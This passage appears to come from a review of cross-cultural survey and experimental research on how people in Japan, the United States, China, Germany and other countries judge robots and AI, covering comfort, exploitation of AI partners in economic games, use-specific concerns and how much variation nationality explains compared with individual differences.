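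As with the Chinese answers about household robots, part of this pattern could come from participants avoiding the ends of the scale. The Japanese averages run only from 5.02 to 7.42, while the American ones run from 3.34 to 8.35. The first experiment was also entirely in English, so some Japanese participants may have been more cautious or unrepresentative.

Cautious answering can't explain the results for Pepper, because giving the robot emotions lowered Americans' comfort by almost a point and raised that of the Japanese by 0.62 points. The Japanese increase was barely significant by itself, but the evidence that the two countries reacted differently is strong (p = .001). Even so, the Japanese were no more comfortable than Americans with the emotional Pepper. The Japanese seem to want a different kind of robot, but not to want robots more than Americans do.

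### Would people cheat a machine?

Attitudes are a poor guide to what people do when they could gain at a robot's expense. For example, a driver who meets an automated delivery van on a narrow street can let it pass or force it to brake. Karpus and colleagues studied such conflicts by having people play two standard economic games online for small amounts of money.

In the Trust Game, the first player can end the game immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then either give both of them 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. They do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can earn more by not cooperating when the other does.

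The researchers compared 600 people they recruited in Japan with 604 Americans from one of their earlier experiments. Each participant played one game once, either with another person or with an AI agent, and knew which it was. The agent cooperated at the same rate as human players in that role. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

| Game and role | Japan, with a human | Japan, with AI | United States, with a human | United States, with AI |
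|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Game, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust Game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

The clearest test of fairness is the choice made by the second player in the Trust Game. This player can take everything, knowing that the first player took a risk by trusting them. Three quarters of Americans repaid another person's trust, but only a third repaid an AI agent's. The Japanese rates were much closer together. The Americans took advantage of the AI agent even though they had no lower opinion of it than of a person. In this role, 83% of them had predicted that it would cooperate.

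The Japanese are not simply more cooperative, either. They cooperated slightly less than Americans with other people, although these differences could be due to chance. Karpus and colleagues cite a survey of 1,506 studies in 70 societies that found little variation in how much people cooperate with each other.

The paper's claim that the Japanese do not exploit machines is stronger than its evidence. Japanese second players repaid the AI agent 10 percentage points less often than they repaid a human. That difference was not significant, but the researchers calculate that, with both games combined, they had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small. The experiment does show that the Japanese exploited machines less than Americans did. The evidence for this comes mostly from the Trust Game, where the interaction between country and type of partner was clear (p = .006). In the Prisoner's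 Dilemma, the difference was in the same direction but was not significant among players who expected their partner to cooperate (p = .33).

### Guilt

After each game, participants rated their feelings from 0 to 6. Americans reported an average guilt of 1.5 after exploiting another person and 0.7 after exploiting an AI agent. Japanese participants reported 2.5 after exploiting an AI agent, more than Americans did after exploiting a person. The Japanese participants felt much the same about exploiting a person or an AI agent. When both partners had cooperated, Japanese players used the ends of the scale as readily as Americans, so a general preference for moderate ratings does not explain the difference.

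Guilt could explain why fewer Japanese participants took the AI agent's points, but the experiment can't show that it does. The researchers made no prediction about emotions, and they measured guilt only after people had acted. The comparison also covers only those who exploited their partner, so it leaves out anyone who held back because they expected to feel guilty.

It is also unclear why the Japanese participants felt guilty. Karpus and colleagues suggest that Japanese people may be more inclined to see robots as beings that people can wrong. They may instead care more about their reputation, even when only a machine is involved, or think of some person who gains when the machine does well. Nobody benefited from the AI agent's points in these games, whereas cutting off a real delivery robot delays a customer's order. The researchers cite evidence that people share more with a computer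 when its earnings go to a human, so Americans might treat a real delivery robot better than they treated the agent in the game.

The study's participants lived only in Japan and the United States, but LMU Munich's press release, *Philosophy* (2025), states that people in the United States and Europe take advantage of robots more than people in Japan do. A separate experiment had found that people in the United Kingdom exploit cooperative machines, but the Japan-US study did not compare Europeans with the Japanese. The result may not extend to the rest of East Asia either. Karpus and colleagues mention a study in which people in China found it more acceptable to mistreat automated vehicles than vehicles with human drivers.

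Such exploitation may also depend on the setting. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) calls people's tendency to cooperate less with AI than with humans the "machine penalty", but argues that in mixed groups, how members behave matters more than whether they are human. Karpus and colleagues tested only pairs of strangers who met once. People who see the same delivery robot in their neighborhood every morning might come to treat it differently.

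In the press release, Karpus conjectures that self-driving taxis might catch on in Tokyo long before Berlin, London or New York, because other road users in Tokyo would treat them better. Courtesy may make such taxis more efficient, but they don't require it. They already operate in several American cities, where the games suggest that people would be quick to take advantage of them.

### Control or connection

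The participants whom Ge and colleagues surveyed had no robot to accept or exploit, only an ideal AI to describe.

The survey is based on a theory about how people see themselves. People with what psychologists call an independent model of the self see themselves as separate from their surroundings and acting on them, so they should want AI that stays under control in the background. People with an interdependent model see themselves as connected to their surroundings and adjusting to them, so they should be more comfortable with AI that takes part in social life and influences people.

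Ge and colleagues first checked this idea in a pilot study of 373 people. Participants chose one of seven pictures in which arrows of different sizes linked a person and the environment. A score of 1 meant that the environment should ideally have a strong influence on the person, and 7 meant that the person should have a strong influence on the environment. European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese participants 3.62. These differences are modest, and cultural group accounted for 7% of the variation in answers.

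In the main survey, participants rated control and connection separately, from 1 to 5:

| What people considered important | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over what the AI does | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| A sense of connection with the AI | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |

The groups differed much more on connection than on control. In a randomly chosen pair of one Chinese and one European American participant, the Chinese participant would value connection more about 79 times in 100, and the European American would value control more about 65 times in 100. The Chinese participants rated control and connection almost equally, so they did not want to give up control in exchange for connection. Across the whole sample, people who valued one more had a weak tendency to value the other less (a correlation of −0.24).

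African Americans resembled European Americans on control but fell between the other two groups on connection, which they valued significantly more than European Americans did. The two American groups also differed on autonomy.

The groups differed most when participants chose between nine pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI. An AI with feelings and emotions appealed to 82% of the Chinese, 44% of African Americans and 24% of European Americans. An AI that both gives care to people and needs it from them appealed to 59%, 31% and 17% respectively. Slightly more than half of the Chinese preferred an AI that interacts with people on its own terms, compared with a fifth of each American group. The forced choice probably exaggerates the disagreement, as it does for the question about autonomy, which was one of the nine.

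The preference for emotional AI fits the Japanese reaction to Pepper. In both cases, East Asian participants liked the idea of a machine with feelings and Americans did not. But this preference may not apply to every kind of machine. Zeng and colleagues found no significant difference between Japan and Germany in how much people wanted the cleaning robot to be humanlike.

The survey doesn't show that models of the self cause the difference. Different people took part in the pilot study and the main survey, so the researchers couldn't check whether people who saw themselves as part of their environment also wanted connection with AI. The value people placed on control and connection explained some of the difference in the kind of AI that Chinese and European American participants preferred, but a large difference remained. The researchers also combined the answers about all six uses of AI,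 which could hide differences between uses. For example, a Chinese participant may want a close relationship with an AI that looks after their health but not with one that checks an assembly line.

### Does animism explain the differences?

Animism can explain Japanese attitudes toward robots only if three things are true. The Japanese must hold more animist beliefs than Westerners. People with such beliefs must see more of a mind or soul in robots. And seeing a mind or soul in robots must make people like them more or treat them better.

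In *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022) measured animism directly by asking 153 people in Japan and South Korea and 160 in Germany and the United States how far they could accept ideas such as a spirit living in the sea. The East Asians scored higher, but region was associated with only about 1% of the variation in answers (p = .037). Only 54 of the participants were Japanese, so the average could hide a larger gap between Japan and the West. Even so, the measured difference is weak support for a broad claim about two civilizations.

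The same participants looked at scenes with a humanoid robot called iCub and judged explanations of its behavior. One explanation might be that iCub was scanning its surroundings, and another that it was interested in the objects there. People with stronger animist beliefs tended more to explain its behavior by thoughts and interests if they were East Asian, and to place the robot closer to a human on a scale if they were Western. Animism therefore seems to affect how people see robots in both regions.

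Castelo and Sarvary found a much larger gap when they asked about robots themselves. On a scale from 0 to 10, Japanese participants' ratings of whether robots have a soul averaged 2.93, and Americans' averaged 0.71. For consciousness, the averages were 3.24 and 1.38. This is the best support for the animism explanation, but the Japanese averages are well below the middle of the scale, so most of the Japanese participants evidently did not think that a robot definitely has a soul.

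The evidence that such beliefs make people more comfortable is weaker. Among Japanese participants who read about the emotional Pepper, those who attributed more mind, soul and consciousness to robots were more comfortable with it, but the correlation was 0.25, or about 6% of the variation. Among Americans, it was 0.08. In the second experiment, people who found robots more lifelike were also more comfortable with them. Nationality still predicted comfort after the researchers controlled for this, so lifelikeness explains at most part of the gap. In the mining dilemma, attributing more mind to robots did not predict how Japanese and American moral judgments differed.

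Some predictions based on animism also fail. If a belief in spirits made machines welcome, the Japanese should have been at least as relaxed as the Germans about the cleaning robot, but they felt more threatened by it. Destephe and colleagues predicted from Buddhist and Shinto traditions that the Japanese would find their walking robot less eerie than the French did, but found no such difference, though their sample was too small to rule one out. Animism might still affect how people see robots, since a machine with a spirit could be frightening as well as lovable. But if it can make people either more or less comfortable, it no longer predicts which country will accept robots more.

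Familiarity with robots, the main rival explanation, has the same weakness. Cross points out that robots are very common in Japanese public spaces and that the government supports them, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of culture. Earlier researchers argued that the Japanese were more negative than Westerners because they knew the limits of robots. Diana and colleagues found the opposite and suggest that familiarity might explain this too, by making robots seem normal. It also isn't clear that ordinary Japanese people have more contact with robots. In the cleaning-robot survey, Germans reported slightly more experience with them, and in Castelo and Sarvary's second experiment, Americans came across robots in the media more often.

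Shinto also can't explain why people in China want a connection with AI. The interdependent model of the self could apply to both China and Japan, but it would have to explain why people in China are apparently more willing than people in Japan to excuse the mistreatment of machines.

The animism explanation is most plausible for the guilt that Japanese players felt about cheating an AI agent, but it is also untested there. Karpus and colleagues asked players how religious they were, but adjusting for this, age, gender and experience of game theory did not reduce the difference between the countries in the Trust Game. But religiosity is a poor measure of animism, because a devout Christian may be certain that machines have no soul. A better test would be to measure players' beliefs about spirits and check whether animists in both countries are less willing to exploit the machine.

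## How much do expectations depend on what the system is used for?

Most comparisons between countries involve a single machine, such as a self-driving car, a cleaning robot or a robot in a mine. For example, Japanese participants felt more threatened than Germans by a cleaning robot in the street. We can't tell from a survey about one robot whether they were warier of robots in general, or disliked that robot but would have been relaxed about one in a hospital.

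The problem is easier to see with a simple formula. A country's average answer about one use of AI has four parts:

average answer = overall average + country + use + the country's special view of that use

The country effect is how favorable people in a country are to AI across all its uses, and the use effect is how favorable people everywhere are to a particular use. When researchers compare two countries on one use, the overall average and the use effect cancel out. The remaining gap combines differences in the countries' general views of AI with differences in their views specific to that use, and researchers can't tell from a single number how much each contributes. With several uses, they can check whether the gap stays the same. If it shrinks or reverses, country and use interact.

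Asking about several uses still doesn't isolate what people think of AI, because someone who objects to autonomous weapons may object to weapons of any kind. To measure the effect of the AI itself, researchers also have to ask about the same job done without it, as Komatsu and colleagues did when they compared a robot with a repairman.

### Four uses in three countries

In June 2021, researchers surveyed 1,075 people in Japan, 1,095 in the United States and 1,086 in Germany, in samples that matched each country's population in age, gender and location. Everyone read four short stories about an AI researcher who is unsure whether to continue a project. The projects were an imitation of a famous dead singer's voice, an AI that serves customers as they shop, an autonomous weapon and a system for predicting crimes. Each story described benefits and worries, such as the fact that the singer had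 never agreed to the imitation.

Participants rated each project from 1 to 7 on whether it was ethical, whether it was acceptable from a traditional point of view, and whether existing laws and policies were sufficient. The researchers used the question about tradition as a proxy for broader social concerns. The table shows where concern differed significantly between countries, after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, interest in science and knowledge of AI.

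| Use | Ethical concern | Social concern | Legal concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead singer's voice | Germany highest, then United States, then Japan | Germany and United States higher than Japan | No significant difference |
| Customer service | Germany higher than United States | No significant difference | Japan higher than United States |
| Autonomous weapons | Japan highest, then Germany, then United States | Japan higher than both others | Japan higher than both others |
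| Crime prediction | United States higher than both others | United States higher than both others | United States higher than Germany |

A general national view of AI cannot explain these answers, because the differences between countries reversed from one use to another. The Japanese would seem relaxed about AI if they had been asked only about the singer, but their answers about weapons alone would suggest that they worry about it more than Germans or Americans do. The Americans were the least concerned about the ethics of weapons and the most concerned about the ethics of crime prediction.

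Cautious answering can't explain these results either. Japanese respondents chose the middle of the scale more often than the others did, yet when asked about weapons they were more concerned than the Germans, whose most common answer about ethics was the most negative one available.

The researchers' explanations each apply to a particular use. Japan's constitution renounces war, which may make any military use of AI less acceptable there. Many Japanese people had also already seen an AI imitation of Misora Hibari, a star who had died thirty years earlier, perform a new song on a popular television program in 2019. Neither explanation depends on the Japanese having a distinctive attitude toward AI, and the first may have little to do with AI. The survey included no ordinary weapon or human detective for comparison, so it can't show whether the responses reflect attitudes toward AI in particular.

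The survey shows that the effect of country depends on the use. It doesn't show whether use or country matters more overall, because the researchers analyzed each use separately. Age had a much more consistent effect, with older people more concerned than younger ones about all four uses on all three scales.

The ratings aren't quite norms for how a system should act, but the ethics rating comes close to a norm about what people may build. The legal rating is harder to interpret, because a person who calls the law insufficient may want the project stopped or may only believe that legislators haven't yet updated it.

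Expectations may differ less between applications that are more alike. Nitto and others asked people in the same three countries about self-driving cars and AI telephone operators. In Japan, 59% were positive about each. In the United States, 61% were positive about the cars and 52% about the operators, and in Germany 49% and 43%. The countries differed by up to 12 points on cars and 16 on operators, while within each country the two uses differed by at most 9. Country mattered more than application here, though two uses are too few to say much about applications in general.

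### Companion, adviser, teacher, doctor

A much larger survey covers four jobs that people usually do for each other. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analyzes answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries, collected in the summer of 2023. Participants said whether they would use an AI companion for day-to-day tasks, talk to a chatbot about a minor mental health problem, let an AI teach their child, and let an AI doctor diagnose them.

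| Role | Average of the 35 countries | Least willing country | Most willing country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 75.7% | 50.8% | 89.2% |
| Mental health adviser | 60.6% | 33.0% | 85.9% |
| Teacher | 49.8% | 24.9% | 77.4% |
| Doctor | 45.3% | 25.6% | 71.3% |

In this survey, application and country matter about equally. The averages for the four roles have a standard deviation of about 13.5 points, and the standard deviation between countries within each role is 12 to 16 points. The companion and the doctor are about 30 points apart. The most and least willing countries are nearly 30 points apart after adjustment for gender, trust in online information, optimism, life satisfaction, anxiety and loneliness.

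Some of the difference between roles comes from the wording. A companion that helps with daily tasks sounds more like a digital assistant than a friend, and Yankouskaya and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have understood "companion" in many ways. The mental health question was limited to a "minor" problem, but the question about the doctor covered illnesses of any severity. If it had covered only colds, the order might have been different.

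People who were willing to give AI one of these roles tended to be willing to give it the others. A statistical model in which a single general willingness influenced all four answers fitted the data well. So people seem to have a general view of AI, at least when every use is a personal service. But the four-use survey found reversals between countries when the uses ranged from pop music to killing.

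The survey can't show exactly how much the gaps between countries depend on the role, because the main model used the same baseline for a country in all four roles. The raw figures suggest that the role matters somewhat, since the highest and lowest countries were 38 points apart for the companion and 53 for the mental health adviser. Gaps between other groups also varied by role. For example, women were 4.3 points less willing than men to use a companion and 14.5 points less willing to accept a diagnosis.

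Willingness was high in Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India and China and low in France, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest several reasons. An AI may be better than nobody where doctors and teachers are scarce, and a chatbot is more private for people who live where seeing a therapist is shameful. Some governments present AI as a route to national progress. They also suggest that people in tight cultures like formal procedures and therefore find it more legitimate to hand decisions to AI.

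They tested none of these ideas, and the last fits poorly with other evidence. Gelfand classes Germany and Austria as tight, yet Germanic Europe was among the least willing regions in a second analysis of the survey. That analysis, which Liebherr, Yankouskaya, Ali and others published in *Telematics and Informatics*, covers all 35,018 participants and groups their countries into nine cultural regions. Dolan (2026) describes it in *Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion*.

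Readiness to use AI was higher in the Arab-Islamic, Confucian Asian, Sub-Saharan African and South Asian regions than in English-speaking countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom. It was lowest in the Nordic and Germanic regions. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 62.5% would use an AI companion, compared with 32.9% in the Nordic countries. In the Arab-Islamic region, 38.1% would use an AI teacher, compared with 17.5% in the Nordic region.

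These percentages aren't comparable with those in the table. The Nordic figure for companions is far below the 50.8% for the least willing country in the first analysis, so the two teams evidently counted willingness differently. Within the second analysis, Nordic participants' answers about companions and teachers differ by 15 points, while the regional gaps are 30 points for companions and 21 for teachers. On these figures, region matters more than role, but the researchers chose the figures as striking examples.

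Liebherr and colleagues tested whether people's psychological needs predict their willingness to use AI in different roles. Competence, the feeling of being capable and effective, was the most consistent predictor and mattered most for AI doctors and teachers. Autonomy here means a person's feeling of control over their own decisions, not a machine's freedom to act. It predicted willingness to use an AI as a mental health adviser or companion, and in South Asia and parts of Europe it also mattered a good deal for the expert roles. Feeling connected to other people had no reliable effect worldwide but mattered in some regions.

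A capable person may feel able to notice when an AI doctor is wrong, which would explain the result for competence. But the survey measured feelings of competence and willingness to accept an AI diagnosis at the same time, with very short questions, so it can't show that one causes the other. The researchers told Dolan that they couldn't establish that the questions measured the same thing in every culture. They also warned that saying yes to an AI diagnosis in a survey is different from accepting one when ill.

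### Why a gap might change with the job

Dong, Conway and colleagues offer a theory of why differences between countries depend on the job. They asked more than 10,000 people in 20 countries about AI in six occupations, including doctor, judge and journalist, according to the Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace*. In their model, people compare the psychological traits a job requires with those they think an AI could have. The bigger the mismatch, the more they fear AI in that job.

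Two countries can therefore differ in what they expect of a job or in what they think an AI can be. Suppose people in both think that an AI could be impartial but not warm. If the first country expects doctors to be warm and the second cares only about their accuracy, the first will fear AI doctors more. The same two countries could feel alike about AI judges, since both want judges to be impartial. Two countries could also agree about what doctors need but disagree about whether an AI can be warm. The researchers report that the two kinds of belief together predict how fears vary from country to country.

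This could explain a reversal without invoking a national attitude toward technology. It would be harder to apply to autonomous weapons, because someone who thinks a job shouldn't exist won't be reassured by a machine with the right traits for it.

### Care robots

In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), 298 health care workers, 152 living in the United States and 146 in Mexico or Chile, watched videos of four robots. One delivers supplies, one helps patients into bed, one monitors vital signs, and the last is a wearable frame that helps patients walk. Every participant rated all four, so differences between the robots' ratings can't come from differences between the people who judged them.

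The table gives the share of the variation in answers associated with the robot's task and with the group of countries.

| What participants rated | Task | Country group |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for their job | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Attitude toward using the robot | 0.6% | 4.9% |
| Intention to use it | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| Confidence in their ability to use it | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ethics of the robot's behavior | 1.6% | 1.1% |

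Country mattered more than the task for usefulness, attitude and intention, which measure acceptance. The task mattered slightly more for the ethical rating, which is closest to a norm because participants judged whether the robot's behavior was fair, morally right and acceptable to their family and culture. All the effects are small or close to medium, so the main result is that neither task nor country changed answers much.

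The Latin Americans had a better attitude toward all four robots than the Americans did, but were less likely to say they would use one within the next year or two. Their average intention was between 3.5 and 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.3 to 4.9 among the Americans. People's answers about intended use depend partly on what is available. Hospitals in Mexico and Chile have fewer robots, so many participants may have liked the machine but doubted that their employer would ever buy it.

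The gap between the groups hardly changed with the task. Interactions between task and country were significant only for intention and confidence, and each accounted for about 0.3% of the variation. This is very different from the reversals over singers and weapons. But all four care robots do useful work in a hospital under medical supervision, which leaves less room for people in different countries to disagree about what the robots are for.

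Londoño and colleagues conclude that caregivers prefer robots for logistics and heavy physical work to robots for close personal interaction. The ratings only partly support this. Both groups gave their best overall rating to the frame that helps patients walk, which is in constant contact with the patient's body. Americans gave their lowest rating to the robot that lifts patients into bed, which is heavy physical work. In written answers, participants in both groups welcomed a lighter workload and more independence for patients, and worried about reliability, human oversight and jobs.

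The comparison has two weaknesses. The Americans answered in English and everyone else in Spanish, so language could account for part of the gap. The researchers also combined Mexico and Chile, which hides any difference between the two.

### Autonomous weapons

Opinions of military AI can vary widely with its use. *An Empirical Examination of the Impact of Cross-Cultural Perspectives* (2021) cites a survey of AI researchers by Zhang and others, in which 58% strongly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons. Strong opposition fell to 20% for military surveillance and 6% for military logistics. All three uses are military, so these researchers weren't simply rejecting any work for the armed forces.

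The paper's own survey covers 48 scholars and policymakers, nearly all living in the Asia-Pacific region. They read about an autonomous system that is working within its manufacturer's specifications when an error makes it attack a civilian vehicle. They then ranked six parties, from the manufacturer to the military lawyers, by how much responsibility each should bear.

Overall, 56.7% of respondents put the manufacturer among the three most responsible parties, 56.3% the designers, and 47% the commander who ordered the system's use. Australians and Americans tended to hold the manufacturer responsible, while Indonesians and Singaporeans more often named the people who had decided to use the weapon. About two thirds of Indonesians and Singaporeans put the commander in the top three, while no Australian put the commander first. Among Singaporeans, 75% put politicians in the top three, compared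 with 67% of Indonesians, 44% of Americans and 30% of Australians.

Only ten Australians, ten Americans and 20 people from all of Southeast Asia took part. The 30% of Australians is therefore about three people, and the 75% of Singaporeans could be three out of four. These samples are too small to establish a difference between nations, though they can suggest a hypothesis about who is responsible for a machine's mistakes. Most respondents were also men with doctorates, whose views may be a better guide to future policy than to public opinion.

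Nobody in any of the countries thought that transparency from the military or the government was unimportant, and 72% called military transparency important for any ethical use of these weapons. The countries differed over openness to outside organizations, which only Australians and one Belgian ranked first or second among six kinds of transparency.

The survey covers only one application, so its results can't separate a country's view of responsibility for AI from its view of responsibility in war. Singaporeans might hold commanders responsible because officers answer for what happens under their command, whatever the weapon. Researchers could test this by asking the same people whether they would blame the hospital director or the manufacturer if a care robot dropped a patient.

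### What a general question hides

In September 2026, two large polling organizations published surveys of AI in general, each covering 37 countries, with opposite headline results. Gallup found that optimism outweighs concern (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). In 34 of the 37 countries, more adults expressed positive feelings than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

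Pew Research Center surveyed more than 50,000 people between February and June (The News International, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*, 2026). *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a mixture of concern and excitement, with pessimism about jobs and inequality. In most countries, more people were concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to a Russian summary of Pew's figures (АПН, *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ*, 2026).

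Both results can be right, because positive feelings about AI are compatible with greater concern about its spread. The answer options also matter. Roser (2026) compared five surveys of Americans in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle answer. The wording changed the size of the negative majority, but all five surveys found more negative than positive views.

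A single question about AI averages over a person's differing views, so people may choose the middle answer for different reasons. One person may be delighted by AI in medicine and appalled by AI weapons, while another has mild doubts about every use. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common worldwide and that the same people often feel both. In an earlier survey of 28 countries, 77% expected AI to improve education, but only 37% expected it to be good for freedom and legal rights.

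People in different countries may also be thinking of different machines. Nitto and others found that the Japanese often associate the word "robot" with a humanoid that talks to people, Americans with robots in homes and shops, and Germans with robots in factories. If the same is true of "AI", people in each country answer a general question about it with a different application in mind. In a survey from 2020 and 2021, 65% of the Japanese called the development of AI good for society, compared with 47% of Americans and Germans. Yet the Japanese were the most concerned of the three about autonomous weapons, which could not have been predicted from these figures.

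General questions about AI are informative because general worry overlaps to some extent with reluctance to give AI particular roles. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily users of AI tended to fear more for the future, a finding Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". Northern Europeans and people in English-speaking countries were also relatively unwilling to give AI the role of teacher or companion. But the paradox also shows that people can use AI every day for their own purposes while fearing what it will do to society.

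South Korea is the best example in Pew's figures, as АПН gives them, of a country that looks enthusiastic or pessimistic about AI depending on the question. It was one of the few countries where more people were excited than concerned about AI in daily life. Yet 76% of South Koreans expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, tied with Australia for the highest share in any country surveyed. They were also the most likely to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, at 54%. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) similarly found that attitudes in 29 countries were "use-specific rather than uniform".

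## Does nationality explain more than the individual does?

To compare disagreement between countries with disagreement within them, researchers have to ask many people in many countries the same questions. The International Social Survey Programme, a collaboration between research institutes around the world, did this in its 2024 survey on digital life. Bautista and colleagues analyzed the answers of about 42,000 adults in 29 countries.

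One question was how worried people were that machines, computer programs and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years. The others were how comfortable, on a scale from 0 to 10, they would be riding in a driverless car and being operated on by a robot. The researchers counted answers from 0 to 3 as uncomfortable. On average across the countries, about 60% were worried about jobs, 57% were uncomfortable with the car and about half were uncomfortable with the operation. Worry about jobs ranged from 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines. Filipinos were also the most uncomfortable with both machines, while people in Japan and South Korea were relatively comfortable.

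Differences between countries made up only about 5 to 7% of the variation in answers, despite the 39-point range across countries. The rest of the variation was between people in the same country.

### How 6% of the variation can mean 22 points

The figure of 5 to 7% is an intraclass correlation (ICC). For yes-or-no answers, the usual model assumes that everyone has some underlying level of discomfort and says yes once it passes a certain point. It also assumes that people vary around their own country's average with a variance of 3.29 (π²/3, the variance of the standard logistic distribution). The formula is then:

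ICC = country variance ÷ (country variance + 3.29)

An ICC of 6% means the country variance is 0.21, because 0.21 ÷ 3.50 = 0.06. The standard deviation between countries is the square root of that variance, 0.46 in log-odds. If 57% of people in a typical country are uncomfortable, the log-odds are ln(57/43) = 0.28. In a country one standard deviation lower, the log-odds are 0.28 − 0.46 = −0.18, so about 46% are uncomfortable. In a country one standard deviation higher, they are 0.74, so about 68% are.

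That 22-point gap could easily matter for policy. Two thirds of people in one country would be uncomfortable in a driverless car, compared with less than half in the other. In a country with 50 million adults, 22 points is 11 million people. A government deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, or a company deciding where to launch them, would have good reason to treat the two countries differently.

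But nationality is a poor guide to any one person. In a group with equal numbers from these two countries, guessing that everyone is uncomfortable would be right for 57 people in 100. Guessing that each person feels the way most people in their country do would be right for only 61.

Some of the 94% of variation within countries reflects misread questions and answers that the same person might change a week later, rather than conviction or personality. If such noise made up 40% of the variation within countries, removing it would raise the ICC, the share of variation between countries, from 6% to about 10%.

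The share also depends on which countries take part. Nineteen of the 29 are European, and none is Latin American or Arab. In the 35-country survey about AI companions and doctors, which included Egypt and Saudi Arabia, the standard deviation between countries was 12 to 16 points, compared with about 11 in the example above. A more varied set of countries would probably produce a higher ICC.

Timing may also have affected the result, since fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026, while AI was changing quickly. *Conditional Values* (2026), which covers attitudes to AI in 24 national samples, points out that when each country takes part only once, researchers can't separate the effect of the date from that of the country. The questions were about comfort and worry, and the countries' share could be larger or smaller for judgments about what a machine should do.

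### Picking two people at random

The same reasoning applies to averages on a rating scale. In the outfit question by Li and colleagues, the ratings of tact had a standard deviation of 1.57 in China and 2.00 in the United States. To find how often a random Chinese participant gives the higher rating, divide the gap between the two averages by the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations:

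(5.14 − 3.94) ÷ √(1.57² + 2.00²) = 0.47

In a normal distribution, 68% of values fall below the point 0.47 standard deviations above the average, so the Chinese participant would rate tact higher about 68 times in 100. This is approximate because real ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 7 and often tie.

The table converts shares of variation into these odds, for two countries with equally large samples and equal spread.

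| Variation associated with country | How often the person from the higher-scoring country gives the higher answer |
|---|---|
| 1% | 56 times in 100 |
| 6% | 64 times in 100 |
| 10% | 68 times in 100 |
| 14% | 72 times in 100 |
| 25% | 79 times in 100 |

Most national differences in this field are small. In both experiments by Diana and colleagues, nationality was associated with about 2% of the variation in Dutch and Japanese attitudes to robots. In the survey about care robots, it was associated with at most 5%.

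A robot that assumed its Chinese owner wanted tact would therefore often be wrong. Language models are prone to this kind of error when researchers use them in place of human respondents, a practice called silicon sampling. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compares models with human participants in the European Social Survey. The models' answers reflected assumptions about a country more than the attitudes of the individual they were supposed to imitate. On some questions the models even ranked countries in the wrong order, mainly because they received a range of numbers without the labels that human participants saw.

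### What do people in one country disagree about?

Age, sex and education explain some of the disagreement within countries. According to Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI*, which covers 25 countries, older people, women, people with less education and those who use the internet less are more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. But these effects are often small. In the 17-country survey reported in *Cross country differences in willingness to use conditionally automated driving systems*, age and gender had little effect on whether people intended to use a partly self-driving car. Such characteristics also hardly predicted people's answers in the Moral Machine.

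Like nationality, personal characteristics can matter more for some uses than for others. Bertoni, Klaes and Pilacinski (2024), in *Human–Robot Intimacy*, reviewed research on robots as intimate partners and found that gender was the main predictor of acceptance. In one experiment they describe, women were much less accepting of a sex robot than of a platonic one, while men felt similarly about both. A person's interest in new sexual experiences also predicted acceptance, and did so better than general personality traits such as openness. They also call culture fundamental, but their evidence for this is mostly about what kinds of robot people in Japan and the United States find appropriate. They do not directly compare how much culture and personal preference each explain.

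### Do personal values predict better than nationality?

People from the same country can differ in how collectivist they are, so their individual values might predict their expectations better than their nationality does. In their paper on care robots, Londoño and colleagues write that individual cultural values predict the social inclusion of robots better than nationality does, and they cite a single experiment as evidence. They also cite Lawrence (2025), who argues that researchers should study norms at the level of individuals as well as societies, but this recommendation doesn't test the claim. They cite the household survey by Li and colleagues as a contrast, but it didn't measure participants' values, so it can't show whether values or nationality predicts better.

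For *Cultural Values, but not Nationality, Predict Social Inclusion of Robots*, Marchesi, Roselli and Wykowska (2021) recruited 60 British and 60 Chinese people to play an online ball-tossing game with a man called Davide and a humanoid robot called iCub. A program controlled both. Each time participants got the ball, they had half a second to decide whom to throw it to. Before the game, they filled in a questionnaire about collectivism, including group loyalty and a preference for harmony.

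Participants who scored higher on collectivism threw to the robot more often, and this relationship did not differ significantly between the two nationalities. The effect was modest. Compared with someone who threw to the robot half the time, a person who scored one point higher on collectivism would do so about 54% of the time.

The paper's title overstates its results, because nationality did matter elsewhere in the experiment. Chinese participants saw the man and the robot as less close to each other than British participants did, and nationality was associated with 6% of the variation in how close participants thought they were. Chinese participants who attributed more intentions to robots also threw to iCub less often, but there was no such relationship among the British.

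The sample may also have made nationality look less important than it is. All the Chinese participants were fluent in English and used Prolific, a British recruitment website, so they were probably closer to the British in outlook than most people in China are. Participants were choosing between a robot and Davide, a white man who shared an ethnicity with many of the British participants but not with the Chinese ones.

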